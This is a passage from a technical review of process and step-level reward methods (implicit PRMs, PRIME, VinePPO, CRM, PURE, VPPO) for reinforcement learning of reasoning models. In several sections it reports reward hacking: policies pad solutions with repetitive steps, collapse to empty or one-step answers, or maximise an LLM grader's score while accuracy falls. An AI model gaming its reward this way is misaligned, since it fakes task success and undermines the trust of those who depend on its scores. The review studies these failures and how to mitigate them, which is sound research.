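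The same analysis explains why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. The log-ratio, averaged over tokens sampled from the reference policy, is minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. If the reference model was just trained on the preferred responses, their probability tends to fall, and some of it moves to responses outside the data.

### Process rewards from outcome labels

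Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, dropped the preference pairs. They define the reward of a response as r_θ(y) = β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) and train π_θ with any outcome loss. With cross-entropy, the loss is

$$-R\log\sigma\big(r_{\theta}(y)\big) - (1-R)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_{\theta}(y))\big).$$

After training, the log-ratio of each step is its process reward, and the running total is the value of the prefix. They call the result an implicit PRM. Their main proposition states that the running total after t steps is

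$$\sum_{i\le t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_{\theta}(y)/\beta}\mid \text{first } t \text{ steps}\big],$$

which is the KL-regularised value for the reward r_θ. The proof is short. For any two language models, the average of π_θ/π_ref over the reference policy's continuations is 1, because the probabilities under π_θ sum to 1. Averaging over what follows a prefix therefore leaves only the ratio for the prefix.

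The proof does not depend on how π_θ was trained, so the proposition holds even if π_θ was trained on unrelated text. It guarantees that step scores are consistent with the outcome score r_θ implied by the model, but not that r_θ resembles the true outcome R.

There is also a limit on how closely σ(r_θ) can match the probability of success. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem with probability p. Since the ratio π_θ/π_ref averages 1 over all the solutions it samples, it averages at most 1/p over the correct ones. With p = 0.20 and β = 0.05, the setting Yuan and colleagues used, the average of σ(r_θ) over newly sampled correct solutions cannot exceed 0.52. A verifier trained with cross-entropy normally learns the probability of success, but this one cannot assign a high probability to typical solutions from its own reference model. It can still rank solutions well, because wrong solutions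 can score far below 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both the starting model and the reference. They then picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three solvers on MATH500, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. The table averages results over the nine combinations of solver and number of solutions. NCA and KTO are two other losses for preference data.

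| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No choice (one attempt) | 39.1 |
| Probability under the untrained Llama model | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 47.8 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | 45.7 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4 |

The Math-Shepherd version took 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training as the cross-entropy version, a large advantage for the latter even if the two are treated as equally accurate. Further training on rollout-based step labels didn't help the DPO version, which averaged 50.1 afterward. Yuan and colleagues cautioned that label noise or their choice of loss might be the reason.

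The second row weakens the result somewhat, because scoring with a model that had no verifier training gave more than half of the gain over a single attempt (although that model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had been through preference training). Best-of-N selection also tests only how well a score ranks complete solutions.

According to a second proposition, the running total lies between the average and the maximum of r_θ over continuations. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it could therefore be more accurate than soft labels, which they think are too low, or hard labels, which they think are too high. But a soft label is an unbiased estimate of the reference policy's success rate, so it is too low only as an estimate of the value under a stronger policy. Lying between the average and the maximum also doesn't make the running total an accurate estimate of either.

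### Updating the rewards during training

An implicit PRM needs only outcome labels, so it can learn from the same solutions as the policy and be updated as the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, an algorithm based on this. The policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one model. Each iteration then proceeds as follows.

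1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem in a batch, and a program grades the answers.
2. A filter removes problems according to the policy's accuracy on them.
3. The implicit PRM takes a cross-entropy step on the outcomes.
4. Each token gets credit from two sources, the outcome reward and the log-ratios of the tokens from there to the end.
5. The policy takes a PPO step with the combined credit.

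Cui and colleagues reported that their method was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training with outcome rewards alone and improved results on hard mathematics problems by 6.9%. Their final 7-billion-parameter model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on average, using about 600,000 sampled solutions in reinforcement learning where the Qwen model used about 2.1 million. They found that updating the PRM during training was essential.

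The telescoping identity suggests another explanation for PRIME's gain. Without discounting, the log-ratios from a token to the end sum to r_θ(y) minus the running total before that token. That running total depends only on the prefix, so it is a baseline and does not change the expected gradient. Ignoring clipping and normalisation, PRIME's expected update is therefore the same as if a learned outcome score, r_θ(y), were added to R. The step scores can reduce noise but cannot shift credit between steps. This explanation is consistent with PRIME's good results, but it does not show that the token rewards are accurate.

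Later comparisons found smaller effects. In a table by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), PRIME's model averaged 48.9 over five benchmarks and SimpleRL-Zero, trained with outcome rewards only, averaged 48.8. Those two models differ in much else besides the reward. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, ran PRIME and outcome-only training from the same four starting models:

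| Starting model | Outcome reward only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 9.2 |

The two Qwen models improved slightly and the two Llama models got slightly worse. Gao and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune PRIME carefully, but a general gain of several points should still have been visible.

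### The log-ratio as a cost

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *PRL*, short for Process Reward Learning, use no reward model at all. They split the KL-penalised objective into a signal for each step, and report improvements both in average accuracy and in the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, a revised version of the same work, give each token i the weight

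$$A - \beta\,(\ell_i + \ell_{i+1} + \dots + \ell_T),$$

where A is the usual group-normalised outcome credit, the same for every token in a response, ℓ_j is the log of token j's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and T is the last token. Common implementations penalise each token only for its own log-ratio. The sum is needed because an early token also determines which prefixes come later, and so how much penalty the policy will pay there.

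The log-ratio has a minus sign here, whereas in PRIME it is a reward. These are compatible because the log-ratios come from different models. PRIME rewards the policy for steps that a separate, outcome-trained model makes more likely than its reference does, while this method penalizes the policy's own departures from the reference. With the raw reward R in place of A, the identity shows that training settles at π\*. If the policy is π\*, the log-ratios from step i onward sum to R − V_β(s_i), so the weight is V_β(s_i). Because this weight is the same for every step the policy might take at s_i, the expected gradient is zero.

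Away from that point, the sum measures how much penalty each choice brings, but the information about which steps lead to right answers still comes entirely from the outcome. The method optimises a penalised objective more faithfully, which is worthwhile, but it doesn't estimate the value of a step.

The revision also explains why the penalty should stay outside the group normalisation. For a 0/1 reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation means that training maximises 2 arcsin √p for each problem instead of the success rate p. Subtracting the penalty from R before normalising would therefore distort both terms. On the revision's larger model, the corrected method improved the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

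### Ranking Q-values instead of classifying steps

Li and Li's process Q-value model avoids measuring success rates in another way. It trains the verifier to rank the steps of a solution in the order their Q-values should have, rather than to classify each step separately. The training still uses ordinary labels of which steps are correct.

Correct steps should have Q-values that rise as the solution proceeds, since fewer steps remain where an error could occur. Wrong steps should have lower Q-values, which fall as errors accumulate. The loss compares the steps within a solution and adds a margin to enforce a wide gap between correct and wrong steps.

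This order depends on the assumption that the policy finishing the solution is much more likely to follow a correct step with another correct step, and a wrong step with another wrong step, than to switch from one to the other. Li and Li assume this of an optimal policy. It is also plausible for a strong solver that rarely notices mistakes.

Both halves of the assumption can fail for real models. If a valid substitution leads to an integral the policy can't solve, the Q-value falls, although the assumed order requires it to rise. Reasoning models that nearly always recover from inserted errors are far more likely to follow a wrong step with a correction than with another error. For these models, the ranking is better understood as a way to learn step correctness than Q-values.

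### How free the rewards are

An implicit PRM needs no step labels, but scoring with it takes two models instead of one. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the second model made sampling and choosing solutions 10% slower overall with a 70-billion-parameter solver and about 50% slower with a 7-billion-parameter one. They found that they could sometimes leave the reference model out of the scoring with little loss.

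The more serious question is whether the individual step values are accurate, because the loss depends only on the total log-ratio of a complete trace. At β = 1, a successful trace that starts from the example prefix and takes the useful step should have a total log-ratio of 0.70, with 0.41 from the useful step and 0.29 from the later steps. A model that assigns 0 to the useful step and 0.70 to the later steps fits the outcome of that trace equally well.

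Unlimited data would remove this freedom, because fixing r_θ for every possible trace also fixes the probability of every trace under π_θ, and therefore the step probabilities. But most long prefixes occur in only one training trace, so how the total is divided among the steps depends on how the model generalises from other problems.

Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that the generalisation can fail badly. Any π_θ is the best policy for the reward it implies. If that reward were R, with β = 0.05, the odds of a correct answer would be e²⁰ (almost 500 million) times the reference model's, and practically every solution would be right. But when Yuan and colleagues used their verifiers to solve MATH500, accuracy fell from 45.2% for the original model to 28.6% for the cross-entropy verifier and 25.8% for the DPO verifier, which was the best at verifying. Only the KTO verifier, the worst at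 verifying, solved more problems than the original model, at 46.6%.

A likely explanation is that the loss lowers the probability of wrong solutions without controlling where that probability goes. Some of it moves to text unlike the training data, which gives that text a high implied reward. The scores can still rank ordinary solutions from other models, because those solutions seldom contain such text. A search or policy that is optimized for high scores would be more likely to produce it.

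Gao and colleagues tested the step scores more directly. Their alternative, IPVRM, keeps the log-ratio but applies the outcome label to every prefix of a trace, as the first outcome-trained value models did. It divides the running total by the number of tokens so far and adds a margin that pushes the scores of successful and failed traces apart. They tested each verifier on locating errors in ProcessBench and on choosing among solutions by the model that supplied its training data.

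| Starting model | F1, implicit PRM | F1, every prefix | Best-of-N, implicit PRM | Best-of-N, every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

The two methods choose answers about equally well, except on the smallest Qwen model, but training on every prefix locates errors better on all four models. DPO's results were close to the implicit PRM's. So a log-ratio trained only on totals can score outcomes well but steps poorly.

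Both methods learn from the same outcomes, so ProcessBench's focus on correctness puts them at an equal disadvantage. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelling prefixes, because the margin and the division by length also differ. The gap is much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, which may mean that larger models divide the total more sensibly. Emphasising early prefixes in the loss made both models tested better at locating errors, and emphasising late ones improved the choice of answers.

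The test solutions in ProcessBench also differ in format from the training solutions because they lack labelled stages such as "assess" and "verify". Log-ratios are sensitive to such changes because they depend on the exact tokens. When Jia and colleagues trained an implicit PRM, they had to leave out the step separators they used for every other verifier, because the separators would have altered the probabilities that make up its rewards. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model? (2025)* analyses how an update on one response changes the implied reward of another. The effect depends on whether the specific tokens match, so raising the reward of a correct step may not raise the reward of the same step in different words. PRIME partly avoids this problem by retraining on the current policy's solutions.

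Training on every prefix also has a drawback. Gao and colleagues point out that because the score is an average log-ratio, the amount a step adds to the total is no longer the change in a predicted chance of success. They use this amount as a local training signal alongside the verified outcome. In reinforcement learning, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 33.5 with outcome rewards alone to 36.3, while Llama-3.2-3B barely changed, from 9.8 to 9.9.

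In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They alternate between updating the policy and the step verifier, and argue that earlier methods either assume too much about the expert or make the policy's outputs collapse into too narrow a range.

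## What step values do in ranking and reinforcement learning

A step verifier scores each step, so its scores must be combined into one per solution before they can be used to choose among finished solutions. If the scores are values, the last one is the natural choice, but developers often use the minimum or the product of all the scores. How the scores are combined matters even more in reinforcement learning, where the policy learns to exploit the rule.

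### Combining step scores

With exact values, all three rules would work. A wrong solution ends at a value of 0, so its minimum and product are also 0. A correct solution that the rollout policy could have written has a positive value at every step, so its minimum and product are positive. Both rules therefore rank it above every wrong solution, even though the minimum and product aren't probabilities of success.

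The rules disagree when the verifier's score for the final answer is not close to 0 or 1. Suppose solution A scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8 after its three steps, and solution B scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The last score ranks A higher, while the minimum and the product rank B higher. If each score were the best possible prediction from the text so far, A would be the right choice, because the last score would already account for whatever lowered the second one. But a real verifier can give a low score at the step where a mistake happens and a high score a few plausible lines later, and the minimum still reflects the low score.

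The minimum and the product also make more sense for verifiers trained on correctness labels. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe the minimum as the typical rule for choosing among solutions. They trained a verifier on the human labels in PRM800K and scored each solution with a weighted sum that stays close to the minimum. Using these scores to choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem gave 62.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote.

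The product of step scores also falls as a solution gets longer. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct given that the earlier ones are, ten steps are all correct 60% of the time and twenty steps 36% of the time. This drop makes sense for correctness scores, because every added step can introduce an error, but not for values, which already include the risk in the remaining steps.

### Scores whose product is a probability

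Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define step scores so that their product does have a meaning. Their method, conditional reward modelling (CRM), assumes that a failed solution enters a "wrong state" at some step and can no longer reach the right answer. The verifier predicts $h_t$, the probability that this happens at step t given that it hasn't happened before. The probability that the solution has avoided a wrong state up to step t is then

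$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1-h_k).$$

For a finished solution of T steps, $S_T$ is the probability that the answer is correct. If h is 0.1, 0.4 and 0 over three steps, S is 0.90, 0.54 and 0.54.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues describe log $S_t$ as the log-likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer, but this is accurate only at the last step. Before that, $S_t$ estimates whether the prefix can still lead to the right answer, while the value estimates how often it will. The example prefix with a value of 0.20 can still succeed, so its ideal $S_t$ is 1. $S_t$ can never rise as steps are added, which is also true of a prefix's correctness but not of its value.

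CRM trains on Math-Shepherd's data. The loss raises $S_T$ for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones, where it also raises the predicted probability that the first wrong state is at the labelled step. The table gives MATH500 accuracy for verifiers that Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained on the same data, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in the first column and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the second.

| Verifier | Best of 128 | Beam search, 100 samples |
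|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | 49.2 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary step verifier | 54.6 | 60.1 |
| Q-value ranking | 55.8 | 61.1 |
| Implicit PRM | 53.0 | 52.6 |
| CRM | 56.6 | 64.1 |

CRM's 0.8-point lead at choosing finished solutions is too small to mean much on 500 problems, and CRM was slightly behind the ordinary step verifier when choosing from only eight solutions. CRM's lead in beam search is more convincing. Beam search compares prefixes from different solutions, which requires scores on a common scale.

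The first-error labels were essential. Without them, accuracy at best-of-128 fell to 38.2%, below the 44.8% from a majority vote. With a tenth of them, it was 47.6%. As with implicit PRMs, outcome labels alone don't determine how to divide the total among the steps.

### Rewards and baselines

In reinforcement learning, a value can be used as a reward, which changes what the policy is trained to maximise, or as a baseline, which only affects the noise in the gradient estimate. PPO usually gets its baseline from a critic, a value function trained alongside the policy.

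Many PPO set-ups also replace part of the outcome with the critic's later predictions, so the critic's errors can change the direction of training.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) found that critics for reasoning had large errors. They estimated the true values of prefixes with 256 rollouts each and compared them with the critic's predictions for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH. The average error was 0.11. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the critic did little better than chance for most of training. It still explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which is usually taken as a sign of a well-trained critic. A critic can reach this range by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't identify which steps help.

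VinePPO replaces the critic with fresh rollouts.

1. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program grades the answers.
2. From the end of each step, the current policy writes K = 9 continuations.
3. The soft labels from these continuations give each step's advantage, which every token in the step receives.
4. PPO updates the policy on the original solutions, and the algorithm discards the continuations.

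In one example, a problem about complex numbers has an estimated value of 0.4. The solution's first step leaves the value at 0.4. The second step multiplies out a product, which raises the value to 1.0, and the remaining three steps leave it there. Only the second step has a nonzero advantage, +0.6. Most steps in the data, like the other four here, had advantages close to zero.

Because the rollouts come from the current policy, the number of rollouts K affects the noise in the gradient but not its expected value. VinePPO's estimates had an average error of 0.03. An average over nine rollouts has a standard error of 0.17 when the true value is 0.5, so most prefixes presumably had values near 0 or 1. The critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution, while the errors of the rollout estimates shrank.

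The table compares VinePPO with ordinary PPO and with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the group-average recipe described in the first section.

| Model and test set | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

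These accuracies are low by current standards, but the comparison with PPO isolates the effect of value estimation, since nothing else differs between the two methods. With RhoMath on MATH, accuracy rose from 19.9% with one rollout per prefix to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine.

All methods trained on 64 solutions per problem, not counting VinePPO's continuations. For a ten-step solution, nine continuations from each of the nine intermediate prefixes contain about 40 times as many tokens as the solution itself. Generating text in large batches takes little time compared with training on it, so a VinePPO update took at most five times as long as a PPO update with the small model and twice as long with the large one. But VinePPO needed fewer updates, and on the same hardware it reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times as fast with RhoMath and 1.51 times as fast with DeepSeekMath. It also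 avoids storing a critic, which Kazemnejad and colleagues put at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Step scores as rewards

When step scores are used as rewards, the rule for combining them becomes part of what the policy maximises. Suppose a problem has a value of 0.6, and two solutions, one with 10 steps and one with 20, keep that value after every step.

| Rule | 10 steps | 20 steps |
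|---|---|---|
| Sum of values | 6 | 12 |
| Sum of changes in value | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum of logarithms | −5.1 | −10.2 |

Summing the step values gives the ten extra steps 6, the same fault that rewarded restatements earlier. Summing the logarithms of the values instead rewards stopping early. The mean treats the two solutions equally, but a policy can raise it by adding steps that score well. If a verifier trained on correctness gives each restatement 0.9, adding ten restatements to a ten-step solution raises its mean from 0.6 to 0.75.

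In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) added the mean step score to the outcome reward. Solutions filled up with verbose, repetitive steps, and average accuracy fell below that of outcome-only training for all three models they tested, by about two points for two Qwen models and eight for a Llama model.

Cheng and colleagues trace such failures to the sum. In their method, PURE, the credit for a step is the lowest score from that step to the end, and steps after the lowest-scoring one get nothing:

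$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w, \end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step t and w is the lowest-scoring step. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight proportional to $e^{-r_t/T}$, where T is a temperature, and then adds the scores up as usual. A small T brings the total close to the minimum.

In one of the paper's training examples, the verifier scores four of the nine steps below zero. The first three steps only plan the solution, and all score well. With summed scores, the opening step gets a credit of +2.54 and the first wrong step gets −1.07, so the policy learns to plan without solving. PURE gives the same two steps credits of −0.14 and −0.32. Every step then becomes less likely, as it would after a wrong answer under outcome training, but the first wrong step is penalized the most.

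Training with summed step scores collapsed almost immediately. With PURE, which uses the minimum step score instead, step scores alone matched outcome training in about 30% as many training steps. The best model also used verified answers for a tenth of the training and averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks. Using the minimum doesn't prevent every kind of reward hacking, because a model can raise the minimum by removing a step, though not by adding one. Two of the three failures that Cheng and colleagues list are solutions with only one step and solutions with no steps.

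In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone, after subtracting the average score, and its responses collapsed to short, meaningless strings. They attribute this to early steps often scoring below average. The accumulated penalty on these steps can outweigh the reward for a good later step, so the policy becomes less likely to reach the later step.

Ding, Lv and colleagues call this a hypothesis and say their proof is incomplete. The proof considers only the sampled step at each prefix, not the alternatives. Once the alternatives are included, subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not. The collapse must therefore depend on finite samples or on errors in the scores. The researchers also conclude that even perfectly estimated process rewards are unsafe to use alone. That conclusion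 is too broad because it would rule out exact advantages under the current policy.

The proposed remedy, PRPO, rescales the scores with a fixed mean and standard deviation, then adds the response's outcome reward minus its group average to every token. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 64.4% with PRPO, 64.2% with PURE and 61.2% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0%, 71.4% and 69.8%, respectively. The result depended heavily on where steps begin and end. PRPO cuts a solution into steps at the points where the model is least certain of the next token. The smaller model scored 29.8% with cuts at equal intervals and 2.4% with random cuts.

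CRM's rewards, log(1 − $h_t$), are never positive, so extra steps can't raise their total, log $S_T$. Zhang, Shan and colleagues justify the rewards as potential-based shaping, but the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that they preserve the true objective. The learned score $S_T$ replaces the outcome, so the policy maximises the verifier's score for the finished solution.

Without any verified answers, CRM averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for outcome rewards, 42.2% for PURE and 36.9% for an ordinary step verifier. Much of CRM's lead over outcome rewards comes from AIME 2024, where it solved 13 of 30 problems, compared with 9 for outcome rewards. On MATH500 and OlympiadBench, which are much larger, its lead was 1.6 and 1.3 points.

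A model can learn to hack reasoning scores even when they aren't used to credit individual steps. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade whole solutions on their reasoning quality. With these grades as the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0%, but later dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 training steps while the reward reached its maximum. They then compared grades only among correct solutions and added the result to the usual outcome credit. This raised peak accuracy to 51.3%, from 46.3% with outcome rewards alone.

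### Limiting the verifier's role

Another way to reduce hacking is to use less of the verifier's output. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the verifier only to find the first error in a wrong solution. They argue that researchers can check a verifier's first-error predictions against ProcessBench, but that a score such as 0.7 has no clear correct value to compare it with. Their method, VPPO, treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. Tokens before it get a credit of α = 0.5, tokens from the error onward get 0, and every token of a correct solution gets 1. VPPO then subtracts the group's average.

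VPPO's step credit mixes correctness with value. If the policy succeeds with probability p after a correct step, the step's average credit before the subtraction is p + 0.5(1 − p). In the earlier example, where a valid substitution led to an integral that the policy could finish only 5% of the time, VPPO would give the substitution about 0.53 instead of 0.05. VPPO also provides a training signal when every solution in a group fails.

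Rewarding the whole correct prefix led the policy to split its work into many tiny steps. Liu and colleagues countered this by not rewarding the end of the prefix, over a length equal to that of the problem statement. The table gives each method's average accuracy over eight benchmarks, and one of the methods mixes the mean step score into the outcome reward.

| Starting model | GRPO | Mean score added | VPPO |
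|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

They also tested whether correct prefixes are worth reusing. On 8 of 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed all 32 attempts but solved the problem at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. This result overstates the benefit of reusing prefixes, because 32 continuations from each of 32 prefixes gave the model 1,024 more attempts at each problem.

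Ye and colleagues use the verifier to select training solutions and keep the outcome as the only reward. Their method, PROF, samples more solutions than it needs and trains on a balanced selection, favouring correct solutions whose steps score well. Average accuracy for the smaller Qwen model rose from 37.2% with GRPO to 40.2% with PROF. For the larger model, it rose from 49.9% to 51.7% with a variant of PROF that also filters the wrong solutions.

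### What training recipes use

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained mainly with rewards for verifiable answers. According to Cheng and colleagues, its developers described their attempt to use step verifiers as unsuccessful. Cheng and colleagues also cite the R1 paper for the risk that a policy will hack a learned reward.

Papers from 2026 indicate that outcome rewards without a critic are still the usual choice. Song and colleagues wrote in September that GRPO and its variants are widely used and support large-scale training of reasoning models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also calls GRPO widely used, and notes that PPO commonly needs a value model about as large as the policy, which takes more memory and computation. These papers describe published methods, so they are weak evidence about recipes that companies keep private. Researchers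 are also still working on critics, such as the "generative critic" described earlier.

Outcome training has also improved. Song and colleagues compared five versions on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base that differed only in the loss used to update the policy. Their own version reached 50.5% on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, 3.1 to 11.0 points above the other four. Most of the gains from step signals described above are smaller than these differences, so an old version of GRPO is a weak baseline for judging them.

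### Comparisons at equal compute

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, provide the most direct test of whether step values are worth the tokens used to estimate them. They cut each solution at five points, sampled one, two or four continuations from each cut, and added the change in estimated value to GRPO's usual credit. The continuations counted towards the token budget. With four per cut, they made up 91% of all generated tokens, so the same budget allowed 50 updates instead of 584.

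The table gives the difference in accuracy from outcome-only GRPO, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The last column compares the two methods after each has run for as long as the step-reward run took to use up its tokens.

| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

After the same number of updates, the version with four continuations was 1.5 points ahead. The step signal therefore makes each update more effective, but in this setting, running more updates with outcome rewards helped more.

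Longer runs narrowed the gap. Given the training time outcome-only GRPO needed to use its full token budget, the step-reward method with four continuations per cut trailed GRPO by 3.3 points. With one continuation it trailed by 1.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A version modelled on VinePPO, which takes four update steps on each batch, also trailed by 1.1. A low-compute learned critic used as a baseline was 0.7 points ahead at equal tokens but 0.7 behind at equal time, because fitting it took extra time.

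These results seem to conflict with VinePPO's faster training, but the experiments differ. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured speed mainly against PPO, which has to train a critic. They also used nine rollouts at every step and models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues used small models, solutions of at most 768 tokens, and cuts at fixed positions instead of between steps. Their main comparison used the same low learning rate for every method. A method that makes fewer but less noisy updates might benefit from a higher rate, so the comparison probably favours outcome training somewhat.

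Methods that score existing solutions with a trained verifier avoid most of this computation during training. VPPO takes about 1.1 times as long per update as GRPO, so extra compute probably doesn't explain its gain of 1.4 to 1.9 points. PROF still led by almost two points when Ye and colleagues matched its estimated compute to GRPO's. PRPO is harder to judge, because scoring lengthened each training step from 47 to 81 seconds and the verifier ran on eight GPUs. None of these comparisons includes the compute needed to build the verifier, which can take millions of rollouts.

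Gains of one or two points can also come from tuning. When Singh and colleagues doubled the learning rate of outcome-only GRPO, the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B rose by 1.9 points, although that of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by about three. A gain this small is good evidence for a step signal only if the researchers tuned the outcome-only baseline as carefully as the method that uses the step signal.
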